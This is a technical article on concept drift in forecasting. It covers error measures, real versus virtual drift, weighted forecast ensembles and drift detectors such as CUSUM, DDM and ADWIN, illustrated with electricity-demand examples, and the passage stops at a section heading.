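# Concept drift in forecasting and the reweighting of forecaster ensembles

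## Forecasts, concept drift and weighted combinations

Forecasting means estimating a quantity before it can be measured. An electricity utility forecasts demand every week to decide how much power to buy or generate for the next seven days, and a shop forecasts sales when it orders stock. The forecasts often come from a model fitted to past data, such as several years of temperatures, calendar dates and electricity consumption. Forecasting this way assumes that customers will respond to cold weather or a public holiday much as they did in the past. Sometimes their behaviour changes, and the forecasts get worse even though the model is the same.

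Machine-learning researchers call such a change concept drift. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, traces the term to Schlimmer and Granger, who in 1986 published an algorithm that kept learning from noisy data as they arrived. By then, statisticians and economists had separately spent years working on combining the results of several forecasting methods, which turned out to be one remedy for drift. A combination that gives more weight to the methods that have recently done best can follow a changing process without anyone rebuilding a model.

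### The forecasting cycle

Suppose the utility makes its forecast on Sunday night. The last data point available then is the forecast origin, and the time from the origin to the period being forecast is the horizon, here one week. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes a repeating cycle of predicting, diagnosing and updating. The current model L_t turns the inputs x_t into a forecast ŷ_t = L_t(x_t). Once the true demand y_t is known, a loss function f(ŷ_t, y_t) measures the error. The utility then adds the new pair (x_t, y_t) to the training data and produces the next model, L_{t+1}, which may be identical to L_t if there is no reason to change it.

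In practice the outcome often arrives late. With a two-week horizon, the utility forecasts week 10 at the end of week 8 and week 11 at the end of week 9, before the outcome for week 10 is known. Gama and colleagues point out that the loop works the same way under delay, only with later updates. This delay handicaps any method that learns from recent errors, because the most recent errors are still missing.

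### Scoring the forecasts

This example uses four weeks of the utility's forecasts, in gigawatt-hours (GWh). The error is the forecast minus the demand, so a positive error means the forecast was too high.

| Week | Forecast | Demand | Error | Absolute error | Squared error | Absolute error as % of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 100 | +2 | 2 | 4 | 2% |
| 2 | 76 | 80 | −4 | 4 | 16 | 5% |
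| 3 | 98 | 100 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 2% |
| 4 | 108 | 120 | −12 | 12 | 144 | 10% |
| Mean | | | −4 | 5 | 42 | 4.75% |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is 5 GWh. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of 42, about 6.5 GWh. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is 4.75%. The mean error, which measures bias, is −4 GWh, so these forecasts were too low on average.

RMSE gives more weight to large errors than MAE does. Had the fourth forecast been 116 instead of 108, the MAE would have been 3 and the RMSE about 3.2, so the larger error that week raises the MAE by two thirds and doubles the RMSE. The extra weight is useful only if a 12 GWh shortfall harms the utility more than three times as much as a 4 GWh one.

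The two measures also favour different forecasts. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, a 2022 tutorial, explains that forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes minimises expected squared error, while forecasting the median minimises expected absolute error. Suppose a shop sells 0, 0, 0 and 10 units of a spare part in four successive weeks. A forecast of zero every week has an MAE of 2.5 and an RMSE of 5. A forecast of 2.5 every week, the true average, has an MAE of 3.75 and an RMSE of 4.3. The zero forecast is better by MAE, but following it would leave the shop permanently out of stock. When weights depend on past errors, the choice of error measure can determine which method gets the larger weight.

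MAPE is popular because it expresses errors as percentages, which can be compared across products. *Error measures*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, explains that raw errors can't be compared this way, since an MAE of 15 is excellent when demand averages 2,000 and poor when it averages 30. But MAPE is undefined when demand is zero, and weeks of very low demand dominate the average, which rewards low forecasts. It also changes when forecast and outcome are swapped. *Forecast Quality* (2026), slides from a forecasting workshop in Kigali, gives the standard example, in which a forecast of 50 against an outcome of 100 scores 50% and the reverse scores 100%. The slides advise anyone still using MAPE to switch. These problems matter little for a utility, whose weekly demand never comes near zero.

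### What changes when a concept drifts

Let x stand for the information the model works from, say next week's temperature, and y for the demand that follows. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x)

P(x) describes how often each kind of week occurs, and P(y|x) describes the demand to expect in a week of a given kind. Under the broadest common definition, which *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) still uses, drift has occurred between time t and a later time t + w if P_t(x, y) ≠ P_{t+w}(x, y). A change in either P(x) or P(y|x) can cause this inequality, and which one changed matters a great deal for a forecaster, meaning any model or rule that issues a prediction before the outcome is known.

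Suppose demand averages 120 GWh in cold weeks and 80 GWh in mild weeks, and half the weeks of a winter are cold. Average weekly demand that winter is then 100 GWh. If three in every four weeks are cold the next winter, the average rises to 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 80 = 110 GWh. Only P(x), here the shares of cold and mild weeks, has changed, so a model that forecasts 120 GWh for cold weeks and 80 GWh for mild ones is as accurate as before.

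Suppose instead that the weather stays the same but many homes replace gas boilers with electric heating, so demand in cold weeks rises to 140 GWh. This time P(y|x) has changed, and the same model's forecast is 20 GWh too low in every cold week. Average demand is 0.5 × 140 + 0.5 × 80 = 110 GWh, as it was in the first case, so the average alone cannot distinguish the two.

Gama and colleagues call a change in P(y|x) real concept drift and a change in P(x) virtual drift, and they hold that only changes that affect the prediction require adaptation. Žliobaitė, a co-author of that survey, had earlier written that the difference is not essential in practice because the two distributions depend on each other through Bayes' rule. They do often change together, but the distinction matters for the utility. Its old records are still good training data after the harsh winter, but its old records of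 cold weeks are misleading after the change in heating.

The line between the two also depends on the model's inputs. If the utility added the share of homes with electric heating to x, the relation between inputs and demand would be stable again, and the spread of electric heating would show up as a change in P(x). In *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) call such missing inputs hidden context. Their example is a model that predicts the Earth's temperature from only location and past readings, and becomes less accurate over time because nothing in its data represents climate change.

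### One term, several meanings

Papers define "concept drift" differently. Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025), in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, reserve the term for changes in the conditional distribution, P(y|x), and call changes in the marginal distributions "temporal shift". *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) uses it more broadly, for any difference between the data distributions at two points in time. The review by Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), *Learning under Concept Drift*, opens by defining it as unforeseen changes over time in the statistical properties of the predicted variable. Under this last definition, both of the utility's winters would count as concept drift, since average demand went from 100 to 110 in each.

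Bayram and colleagues collected the terms used in two decades of papers and found that some terms have several meanings and some kinds of drift have several names. "Concept shift", for instance, can mean a change in P(y|x) or any sudden drift. Econometricians call a sudden change in a series a "structural break", a concept that overlaps heavily with sudden drift.

From here on, concept drift means a change in P(y|x), and input shift means a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. This narrow definition of concept drift is more useful for forecasting because it covers only the changes that turn a good rule into a bad one.

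### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift can also be sudden, gradual or incremental. In sudden drift, the process changes from one state to another at a single point. For example, if the largest factory in town shuts on a Friday, the same weather brings less demand from Monday. In gradual drift, the old and new states alternate for a while, with the new one becoming more frequent, as when office workers stay home in some weeks, go back in others, and a year later hardly go in at all. In incremental drift, the process changes through many small intermediate steps, as when a few more homes install electric heating each month. Many authors separate incremental from gradual drift, while others call both gradual.

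Recurring drift is a return to an earlier state. *CaDrift* (2026), a paper on generating artificial drifting data, gives the change of seasons as the most intuitive example. Žliobaitė counts a seasonal pattern as drift only if its timing is uncertain, because a model can simply learn a fixed schedule. Ice cream sales, for example, peak every summer, but the week of the peak depends on the temperature and other factors. The two positions are fairly close, because a regular change such as December's acts as drift only for a model that doesn't have the calendar among its inputs.

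A single odd week is not drift. If a storm cuts the power for two days, demand collapses and then returns to normal, and a model that adapted to the collapse would be wrong the week after. Bayram and colleagues cite a proposal to define drift as a change in which the new state lasts for more than one time step. This requirement helps in principle, but after the first strange week nobody at the utility can know whether a second will follow. Žliobaitė makes the same point about the early stage of gradual drift, when the first few cases from the new state look like noise.

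The types of drift also lack sharp boundaries. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) finds that informal definitions tend to assume a quiet period before and after each change. Without these periods, a run of small abrupt changes is hard to distinguish from one long continuous drift. Time scale also matters, since the spread of electric heating appears as a smooth slope on a ten-year chart but is not visible on a ten-week chart.

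### Combining several forecasts

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) begins its history of the field in 1906, when the statistician Francis Galton visited a competition to guess the weight of an ox and found that the average of 787 guesses was very close to the truth. The modern literature starts with a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger (the economist Clive Granger, not the Granger of 1986), who worked out how to weight two forecasts to minimize the variance of the combined error.

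An ensemble is a set of forecasters whose predictions someone combines into one. In the usual, linear form each forecaster i has a weight w_i, and the combined forecast is the weighted sum

ŷ = w_1 ŷ_1 + w_2 ŷ_2 + … + w_N ŷ_N

with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. A weight is then simply a share: a forecaster with weight 0.5 supplies half of the combined number.

Suppose the utility runs three forecasters. One repeats last week's demand and gives 100 GWh for the coming week. Another repeats the demand of the same week last year and gives 110. A temperature model gives 120. With equal weights the combined forecast is (100 + 110 + 120) / 3 = 110. If the temperature model has been the most accurate lately, the utility might prefer weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and then the combination is

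0.2 × 100 + 0.3 × 110 + 0.5 × 120 = 20 + 33 + 60 = 113.

If demand is 116, the equal-weight forecast is 6 too low and the weighted forecast is 3 too low. The temperature model alone is 4 too high, so the weighted combination is more accurate than any of its members. This is possible because the forecasts lie on both sides of the outcome and their errors partly cancel. If demand is 104, the weighted forecast of 113 is 9 too high, while the equal-weight forecast is 6 too high. If demand is 130, any choice of weights gives a forecast at least 10 too low, because a combination of this kind always lies between its lowest and highest members, here 100 and 120.

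Equal weights need no record of past errors, and Wang and colleagues report that more elaborate schemes often fail to beat them. The main argument for unequal weights is that the process being forecast can change. Forecasters adapt at different speeds, which Wang and colleagues give as one reason combinations do well when a process is unstable. When the factory closes, the rule that repeats last week's demand catches up within a week. The rule that looks back a year stays wrong for a year, and the temperature model stays wrong until someone refits it. In a calm year the ranking may well be the reverse. No fixed set of weights suits both situations, so the weights are indexed by time, w_{t,i}, and a rule recomputes them as outcomes come in.

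Žliobaitė describes such a weight as a model's expected competence in the nearest future, usually judged from its past performance. Judging it this way means assuming that the next observation will come from the same source as the latest ones. According to Žliobaitė, most methods make this assumption but few authors state it.

Reweighting is meant to shift the combined forecast towards the forecasters that suit the current state of the process, without anyone needing to know in advance which ones those are or when the state will change. It works to the extent that the forecasters with the smallest recent errors also have the smallest errors next week.

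## How a change in the data raises forecast error

The utility's forecast for next week can miss because the model is wrong on average for weeks of that kind, because it has picked up accidents of the particular weeks in its training data, or because demand does something that none of the inputs could have revealed. A change in the process that generates demand can increase any of these errors, but no choice of weights can remove the last one.

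### Bias, variance and noise

Write demand as y = f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the average demand in weeks with inputs x, and ε is a random remainder with mean zero and variance σ². The forecast ŷ is random too, because a different set of training weeks would have produced a slightly different model. If the forecast is independent of ε, the expected squared error is

E[(ŷ − y)²] = (E[ŷ] − f(x))² + Var(ŷ) + σ²

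The terms on the right are the squared bias, the variance of the forecast (or estimation variance) and the noise. *DeepBooTS* (2025), which presents a forecasting network meant to resist drift, derives the same sum with an added term for correlation between the forecast and the noise. That term is zero for a future week, but fitting pulls the model towards the noise in the training weeks, so the term is not zero there and the training error looks too small.

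Suppose weekly demand varies around 100 GWh with a noise variance of 100, and the forecast is the average of 25 past weeks. The forecast has a variance of 100/25 = 4. The expected squared error for a new week is the sum of squared bias, variance and noise, 0 + 4 + 100 = 104, which gives an RMSE of 10.2 GWh. On the 25 training weeks, the expected squared error is only 96. Some rise in error after a model goes into use is therefore normal even without drift.

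Concept drift moves f(x) away from what the model learned, which raises the bias. Input shift leaves f(x) alone but can bring inputs that were rare in training, which raises the variance. For a straight line fitted to one input, the variance is (σ²/n)(1 + z²), where n is the number of training weeks and z is the distance of the new input from the training average, in standard deviations. With the numbers above, the variance is 4 at the average training temperature and 40 at three standard deviations from it. If the true relation is curved, the line is also biased at inputs far from the average. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025), on forecasting stock returns, proves an error bound with one term for how far the best model at an earlier date lies from the best model now, and another for how much the inputs have changed.

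A change in the data can also add noise. If many homes install solar panels, demand on the grid varies more with cloud cover, and forecasters without cloud data can't predict that variation. They all lose accuracy, so shifting weight among them does not remove the added error.

### A drop in level, a missing season and an early one

The table shows the formula's results for the simple model above and the three changes below, with the estimation variance fixed at 4.

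| Situation | Squared bias | Variance | Noise | Mean squared error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable process | 0 | 4 | 100 | 104 | 10.2 |
| Level drops by 30 | 900 | 4 | 100 | 1,004 | 31.7 |
| Model omits a season of amplitude 20 | 200 | 4 | 100 | 304 | 17.4 |
| The same season arrives a month early | 54 | 4 | 100 | 158 | 12.6 |
| Noise variance doubles | 0 | 4 | 200 | 204 | 14.3 |

In the first case, the town's largest factory closes and average demand falls from 100 to 70 GWh. The model still forecasts 100, so its bias is 30 GWh, its squared bias is 900, and its RMSE triples. Econometricians call such a change a location shift. The Economics Observatory describes it as the basic cause of forecast failure, in which outcomes fall far outside the usual range of error.

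Once the utility has seen four weeks at the new level, it could discard the old data and average just those four. The bias disappears, the variance of the average rises from 4 to 100/4 = 25, and the RMSE is √(100 + 25), or 11.2. Retraining on recent data reduces bias but increases variance, and after a drop this large the reduction in bias matters far more.

In the second case, the model leaves out a yearly cycle in demand that peaks 20 GWh above average and falls to 20 GWh below it. The squared gap is 400 at the peak and the trough and zero when demand crosses its average. Its mean over a full cycle is half of 400, so the omission adds 200 to the mean squared error. But it added the same 200 in the training years, so the utility knew from the start that this model's RMSE was about 17. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) reports that in economic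 forecasting a badly specified model rarely causes forecast failure by itself, while structural breaks do, especially location shifts. The demand example helps to explain why, since the error from a flaw that was present in training is already part of the error the forecaster expects.

A model can make unexpected errors if its training data cover only part of the seasonal cycle. For example, a model that averages the 13 weeks around the winter peak forecasts about 118 GWh, which is 38 GWh too high by the summer trough.

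In the third case the model includes the season, but the season comes a month early, which is a phase error of 30 degrees. For amplitude A and phase error φ, the average squared bias is A²(1 − cos φ), here 400 × 0.134, or about 54. The errors are largest in spring and autumn, when demand is changing fastest, and almost vanish near the peak. At a phase error of two months (60 degrees), the average squared bias reaches 200. With a larger phase error, the utility would do better with a model that ignored the season.

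A seasonal change that the model already represents is not drift. When the season arrives on time, demand swings by 40 GWh between winter and summer, which is more than the drop from losing the factory, but the bias stays at zero.

Many forecasters take recent outcomes as inputs, so their forecasts at least partly follow a drop in level. For example, a model that forecasts 20 GWh plus 0.8 times last week's demand is correct when demand is steady at 100 GWh. When the closure cuts demand to 70 GWh, the forecast is 30 GWh too high in the first week. After that it is 20 + 0.8 × 70 = 76 GWh, which is 6 GWh too high, and it stays there until someone refits the model. *GatedLinear* (2026) shows that, in general, a linear model on past values stays biased after a level shift unless its weights sum to one. The bias is the size of the shift times one minus the sum of the weights, here 30 × 0.2 = 6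 GWh.

The rule that repeats last week's demand puts all its weight on one week, so it has no lasting bias after the level shifts. But it copies last week's noise into the forecast, so on a stable series its expected squared error is 100 + 100 = 200 and its RMSE is 14.1, against 10.2 for the long average. *GatedLinear* calls a design based on week-to-week differences theoretically necessary for drifting data, but the proof assumes a series that wanders with no fixed level. Where the level holds for years, such a design adds error every week to guard against a rare shift. The last-value forecast also fails when the process switches back and forth quickly, because the last value goes out of date, as happened in the artificial tests of *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026).

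### Why a brief shock does lasting harm

Suppose a storm cuts one week's demand from 100 to 40 GWh and the next week is normal. Leaving noise aside, every forecaster that expected 100 is 60 too high in the storm week, and nothing in past demand could have prevented that. The later errors come from the storm week's place in the data:

| Forecaster | Later error caused by the storm week |
|---|---|
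| Repeat last week | 60 too low, one week later |
| Average of the last four weeks | 15 too low, for four weeks |
| Same week last year | 60 too low, one year later |
| Average of 25 weeks, refitted to include the storm | 2.4 too low, until the week leaves the training data |

The first three forecasters err because of their lagged inputs, the past outcomes they use to predict the next one. In the last row the error comes from the training data, which can distort the relation a model learns as well as its level. If storms tend to come in cold weather, the model may have ten cold weeks to learn from, nine at 120 GWh and one at 40 GWh. It then predicts 112 GWh for a cold week, which is 8 GWh too low, at the times when a shortfall would hurt the utility most.

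A longer shock fills more of a model's lagged inputs and training data. The lockdown that cut French electricity demand in spring 2020 lasted eight weeks, long enough to fill every input of a four-week average. A surge of donations after a hurricane can likewise fill the inputs to a food bank's forecasts. A shock may also make the process itself more volatile. In one of the artificial processes in *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting*, an outlier raises the scale of later values, so the noise term grows too. Deleting the shock from the data protects the model only if the old state returns, and otherwise removes the most useful weeks.

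### Temporal shift, macro-drift and micro-drift

Two recent methods divide these changes into kinds and treat each kind separately. ShifTS, which Zhao and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, deals first with temporal shift, such as a change in level or spread, and then with concept drift. To handle temporal shift, it subtracts the mean of the recent window, divides by the window's standard deviation, makes a forecast on that scale, and then reverses the two steps. After the factory closure, a window with a mean of 70 gives a forecast near 70, which removes most of the bias in the first case.

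To handle concept drift, ShifTS looks for relations that stay the same throughout the training data. It cuts each additional series, such as temperature, into overlapping slices that cover both the past and the period to forecast. It learns a weight for every slice, drops those with low weights, and sums the rest into a single substitute input. When the model is in use, the future slices are unknown, so it must forecast the substitute input before the target.

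The tests cover exchange rates, weekly counts of flu-like illness and the temperatures of electricity transformers. Crossformer, an older forecasting network, had a mean squared error of 3.71 on the flu data (in standardised units). Just normalising the level and spread of the data reduced this to 0.82, and the full method, ShifTS, reduced it to 0.67, so normalising accounted for about 95% of the improvement. Four methods aimed only at concept drift reduced it to 2.04 at best. On exchange rates, those four did no better than the untreated network, and a more elaborate normalisation method had a lower error than ShifTS (0.415 against 0.470). Newer networks that already normalise their inputs improved less, by about 5% to 15% for one called iTransformer.

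This supports the order that Zhao and colleagues recommend, since most of the increase in forecast error in these series came from changes in level and spread. The result may not hold for every series. Zhao and colleagues left out the common traffic, weather and household-electricity benchmarks because these are nearly stationary, and they offer no theory of how much either correction should help.

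*Learning to Extrapolate and Adjust* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which presents LEAF, divides changes in the data by how long they last. Macro-drift is stable and continues from one period to the next, as when a growing population raises electricity use year after year. Micro-drift is brief and erratic, as when rain or a holiday changes a single day's traffic. Because both can occur at once, Chen and colleagues find the usual labels of sudden, gradual and recurring drift hard to apply to demand data.

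LEAF updates its forecasting model at regular intervals. For each past period, it computes a short list of numbers that encodes the best model parameters for that period, and a second network extrapolates from the last few lists to the next one. This step addresses macro-drift, where even the best current model will soon be out of date. A further small adjustment for each individual forecast addresses micro-drift. Across six datasets and five kinds of network, LEAF reduced error by 14.4% compared with the second-best method. In a test with a simple linear model on one electricity series, fine-tuning on recent data gave a mean squared error of 0.723. Adding the extrapolation step reduced this to 0.658, and adding the individual adjustments reduced it to 0.604.

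### Telling drift from a harder period

A rising error may mean only that the period was hard to predict. The remedy is to compare two models on the same test weeks, one fitted long ago and one fitted to recent data. Both face the same noise, so it cancels when one error is subtracted from the other:

MSE_old − MSE_new = (bias²_old − bias²_new) + (Var_old − Var_new)

If the noise variance doubles to 200, the old model, an average of 25 weeks, has a mean squared error of 204. A new model fitted to 25 of the noisier weeks has an error of 208, slightly worse than the old one. If demand has dropped by 30 instead, the old model's error is 1,004 and the new model's is 104. A forecaster looking only at the old model would see its error rise in both cases.

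Zhou (2025), in *Concept drift of simple forecast models as a diagnostic*, applied this comparison to daily temperature and sea-level air pressure from ERA5, a gridded reconstruction of past weather. At every grid point, Zhou fitted one set of simple linear models to 1950–1959 and another to 2000–2009, then tested both on the same days in 2020–2024. Over Western Europe, the 1950s models had an RMSE 0.09% higher than the 2000s models when predicting tomorrow's value from today's at the same point, and 0.25% higher when also using neighbouring points.

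These effects are statistically significant but tiny for a gap of half a century. They grew to 3.1% for pressure and 3.2% for temperature once Zhou filtered out all variation on timescales shorter than six days. Part of that growth may be arithmetic, because filtering removes noise from both models' errors, so the same bias makes up a larger share of what remains. The paper also gives 1.81% for unfiltered data soon after the 0.25%, without explaining the difference. ERA5 is also less reliable before the satellite era, so some of the old models' extra error may come from poorer training data.

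On the filtered pressure data, the 1950s models were worse at 65.7% of grid points in the northern mid-latitudes and better at the rest. The size of the gap was almost unrelated to changes in day-to-day variance (a correlation of 0.08) and somewhat related to changes in how long pressure patterns persist (0.29). The places where the weather had become more variable were therefore mostly not the places where the old rules had failed, as we would expect if noise and bias are separate problems.

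When no newer model is available, a different kind of forecaster can serve as the reference. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) compared AI weather models with HRES, a European physics-based forecasting system. Errors for both HRES and the AI models peaked in 2020 and fell over the next two years, and the gap between them did not consistently grow after the AI models' training data ended. The most likely explanation for the peak is that 2020 was a hard year to forecast.

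AI weather models have a bias that fits drift. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, examined two, FourCastNet and Pangu, whose training data centre on the late 1990s. The models' forecasts of northern winter land temperatures for 2020–2025 were too cold by 0.07 to 0.45 K on average, and resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier. Nine days ahead, the hottest tenth of FourCastNet's forecasts were 0.91 K too cold, while the coldest tenth had almost no bias. The training data held two to three times as many days from the cold end of today's range as from the hot end. This looks more like input shift than a change in the laws of weather, and it shows that input shift can bias forecasts when a model has seen too few similar cases.

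The two weather findings are compatible because RMSE squares errors, so a small bias adds little to it. If a model's RMSE is 2 K, adding a bias of 0.45 K raises it only to 2.05 K. Averaging over time can also hide drift. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) notes that several breaks may offset one another, so a model does about as well on average as it did in training.

A comparison of old and new models must also account for the amount of training data. Chen and colleagues froze one model after the first 10% of each series and another after 70%, then tested both on the last 30%. On one electricity series, the linear model's mean squared error fell from 0.666 to 0.638 with the later data, and to 0.624 with continued retraining. But the later model was trained on seven times as much data, which lowers variance even without drift. On a series of transformer temperatures,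 the later model did worse, with an error of 0.753 compared with 0.679 for the early one.

### How often models lose accuracy with age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (July 2022), the largest study of model ageing covered here, Vela, Sharp and colleagues paired four standard kinds of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments, training the model on one year of data up to a random date and testing it at a random later date. Error grew with the age of the model in 91% of the 128 pairs. The researchers had excluded datasets with abrupt changes, so such changes did not cause the increase.

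The 91% covers increases in error in simulated deployments, some of them gradual, so it is not the share of deployed models that fail, as people sometimes quote it. The design also doesn't separate drift from a change in how hard the data are to forecast. Each result is the error at the later date divided by the error at the training date. If a share price doubles and a model stays wrong by the same 2%, its squared error quadruples without any loss of skill. Eleven of the 32 datasets were share prices. Comparing each old model with a newly trained one on the same test days would have removed this problem.

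The differences between models are harder to explain away. On the same weather data, a neural network was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear regression stayed accurate throughout. Another network was trained on three months of weather. Its errors rose and fell with the seasons and peaked higher than those of the same network trained on a full year. The 13-week demand model above behaved similarly.

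*On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) tested models that each cover many products, using two retail datasets. It found, however, that retraining less often did not harm accuracy overall. Training once reduced computing time by about 90%. On one of the datasets, periodic retraining was more accurate than continuous retraining. One possible reason is that these models take recent sales as inputs, so a change in the level of sales affects the forecast without retraining.

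In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) arranged model tests in a grid they call a temporal drift matrix. Each row is a model trained on all data up to some date, and each column is a test period. Along a row, both the model's age and the difficulty of each period affect the error. Each column compares older and newer models on the same data.

One result that bears on the choice of weights comes from work on classification and rating prediction, not forecasting. When image networks predicted students' recorded sex from American school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013, the best were about 93% accurate on the period they had trained through and 79% on later ones. A small, crude network fell only from 69% to 62%. The accurate networks lost about twice as much but were still ahead on average, though the small network overtook them at the longest gaps between training and test.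 In a task of sorting scientific abstracts by subject, most kinds of model started with similar accuracy and lost about 3 points.

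## Detecting drift and deciding whether to act

Fitting a new model and testing it beside the old one shows whether the old one is out of date, but doing this every week takes about as much work as retraining every week. A drift detector is a rule that takes less work to apply and raises an alarm when errors or data differ too much from those of an earlier period. Most detectors monitor the forecaster's errors. Others compare recent inputs, such as temperatures, with older ones, so they don't require outcomes.

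### Adding up the excess error

Suppose the utility's forecasts normally miss by 10 GWh. A one-sided cumulative-sum detector (CUSUM) keeps a running total S of the error beyond that level, after allowing a tolerance of 2 GWh:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − 10 − 2)

Here e_t is the absolute error in period t. The total S never goes below zero, so a long run of good forecasts cannot hide a later problem. The detector raises an alarm when S passes a threshold, here 40. The table shows how long the alarm takes if the error jumps to a new level and stays there.

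| New error | Added per period | Alarm at threshold 40 | Alarm at threshold 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | nothing | never | never |
| 13 | 1 | after 41 periods | after 21 periods |
| 18 | 6 | after 7 periods | after 4 periods |
| 30 | 18 | after 3 periods | after 2 periods |

The lower threshold detects drift faster but causes more false alarms. If errors in a stable process are independent, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 8, a standard approximation gives one false alarm about every 140 periods at a threshold of 40, and about every 27 at a threshold of 20. For weekly forecasts, that is one every nearly three years compared with two a year.

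A single extreme week can also trigger the alarm. A storm that leaves the forecast 60 GWh too high adds 48 to the total. Capping each week's contribution at 15 prevents this, and a weekly error of 18 GWh still triggers the alarm after 7 weeks.

The Page-Hinkley test works in nearly the same way, but uses the running average of all errors so far as the normal level. That level doesn't have to be set in advance, but the average rises after a change, which delays the alarm.

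The Drift Detection Method (DDM) was designed for classifiers, whose predictions are either right or wrong. To use it on forecasts, the utility could count any error above 20 GWh as a miss. DDM tracks the share of misses p since monitoring began and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of forecasts. It stores p and s from the point where their sum was lowest. DDM issues a warning when the current p + s reaches the stored p plus twice the stored s, and an alarm when it reaches the stored p plus three times the stored s. Lu and colleagues explain in their review that DDM starts training a replacement model at the warning and switches to it at the alarm.

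DDM averages over the whole record, so a long stable history makes it slow to detect a change. With 10% misses over 100 forecasts, s is 0.03 and the alarm level is 0.19. If the miss rate then rises to 50%, DDM reaches that level after about 17 more forecasts. After 1,000 forecasts at the same 10% miss rate, detecting the change takes about 49 more. A later version, RDDM, discards old results to shorten the delay.

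### ADWIN step by step

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which adjusts the length of its own window of past errors. After each new outcome it does the following:

1. Scale the new error to lie between 0 and 1, and add it to the window.
2. Cut the window at every possible point into an older part with n₀ errors and a newer part with n₁ errors, and take the average of each part.
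3. For every cut, compute the threshold ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where n = n₀ + n₁, m = n₀n₁/n, and δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm.
4. If the two averages differ by more than ε at any cut, raise an alarm, drop the oldest errors and repeat the test until no cut fails.

The window therefore grows while the process is stable and shrinks after a change. The threshold follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded numbers can stray by chance. Dividing δ by n accounts for testing many cuts. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* describes m as the harmonic mean of the two lengths, but the harmonic mean is twice the correct value, n₀n₁/n. Using the harmonic mean would lower the threshold by a factor of 1.41, and the inequality would no longer support the guarantee.

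If the largest possible error is 50 GWh, a normal error of 10 GWh becomes 0.20 and an error of 18 GWh becomes 0.36, a difference of 0.16. With δ = 0.002, 1,000 old errors and 300 new ones, m is 231 and ε is 0.179, which is larger than the difference, so ADWIN raises no alarm. With 500 new errors, ε falls to 0.150 and it does. ADWIN needs about 410 new errors to raise the alarm, whereas CUSUM needed 7. Collecting 410 errors takes 17 days with hourly forecasts but almost 8 years with weekly ones.

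ADWIN is this cautious because its threshold has to hold for any distribution of errors. Common implementations also use the variance of the errors, which shortens the delay in this example to somewhat under 150. Even so, ADWIN suits hourly or faster data, and a utility with one forecast a week would do better with CUSUM.

### Seasons and correlated errors

These thresholds assume that a stable process has independent errors with the same distribution all year. A utility's errors usually violate both assumptions. Suppose they average 14 GWh in the winter half of the year and 6 GWh in the summer half. The yearly average is 10, so the CUSUM total grows by 2 in each winter week and passes 40 after 21 weeks. The utility would get an alarm every winter, even if its model were no worse than the winter before.

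One remedy is to replace the fixed 10 with the average error in the same season last year. The winter level is then 14, ordinary winters cause no alarm, and a rise to 22 triggers one after 7 weeks. An unusual winter last year would distort the comparison, so averaging over several years helps if the records go back that far. The utility could also divide each error by the usual error for its time of year and test the ratios.

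Errors are correlated when one large error tends to follow another. This happens whenever the horizon is longer than the interval between forecasts. If the utility forecasts two weeks ahead every week, an unexpected cold spell affects two forecasts before it shows up in any error. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation fades geometrically, the variance of a long average is three times what the formula for independent errors gives. With a limit set at three standard errors by that formula, the false alarm rate rises from about 0.13% of checks to about 4%. Multiplying the limit by √3 corrects this, as does testing the averages of longer blocks, such as months.

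The detector can also monitor the gap between the forecaster's error and a simple benchmark's error, which removes much of the seasonal effect.

### Alarms from the inputs

Input-based detectors usually apply a statistical test to two windows of data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between the windows' cumulative distributions. KSWIN applies this test to errors and raises an alarm when the gap exceeds √(−ln α / n), where n is the size of each window and α is the significance level. The same rule works on an input such as temperature.

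In the earlier example, the share of cold weather rose from a half to three quarters and the demand model stayed as accurate as before. If cold and mild temperatures don't overlap, the gap is 0.25. With 100 days from each winter and α = 0.01, the threshold is 0.21, so the detector raises an alarm even though no action is needed. When homes switched to electric heating, temperatures stayed the same but the model's forecasts became 20 GWh too low in every cold week. The input detector would miss this change.

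Gu, Lu and colleagues (2024) write in *A Neighbor-Searching Discrepancy-based Drift Detection Scheme for Learning Evolving Data* that a major limitation of tests on the data distribution is that they cannot separate these two cases, which leads to unnecessary model maintenance. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found this problem in a fraud-detection dataset of 590,000 card transactions. By the middle of the data, 190 of the 428 inputs had shifted significantly, yet a model trained on earlier transactions showed no consistent loss of accuracy.

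Input-based alarms are most useful when outcomes arrive late. The error of a year-ahead forecast cannot be measured for twelve months, but an unusual input can be detected immediately. An alarm is a reason to check whether the training data contain similar cases, since models can be biased where such cases are rare.

### Comparisons of detectors

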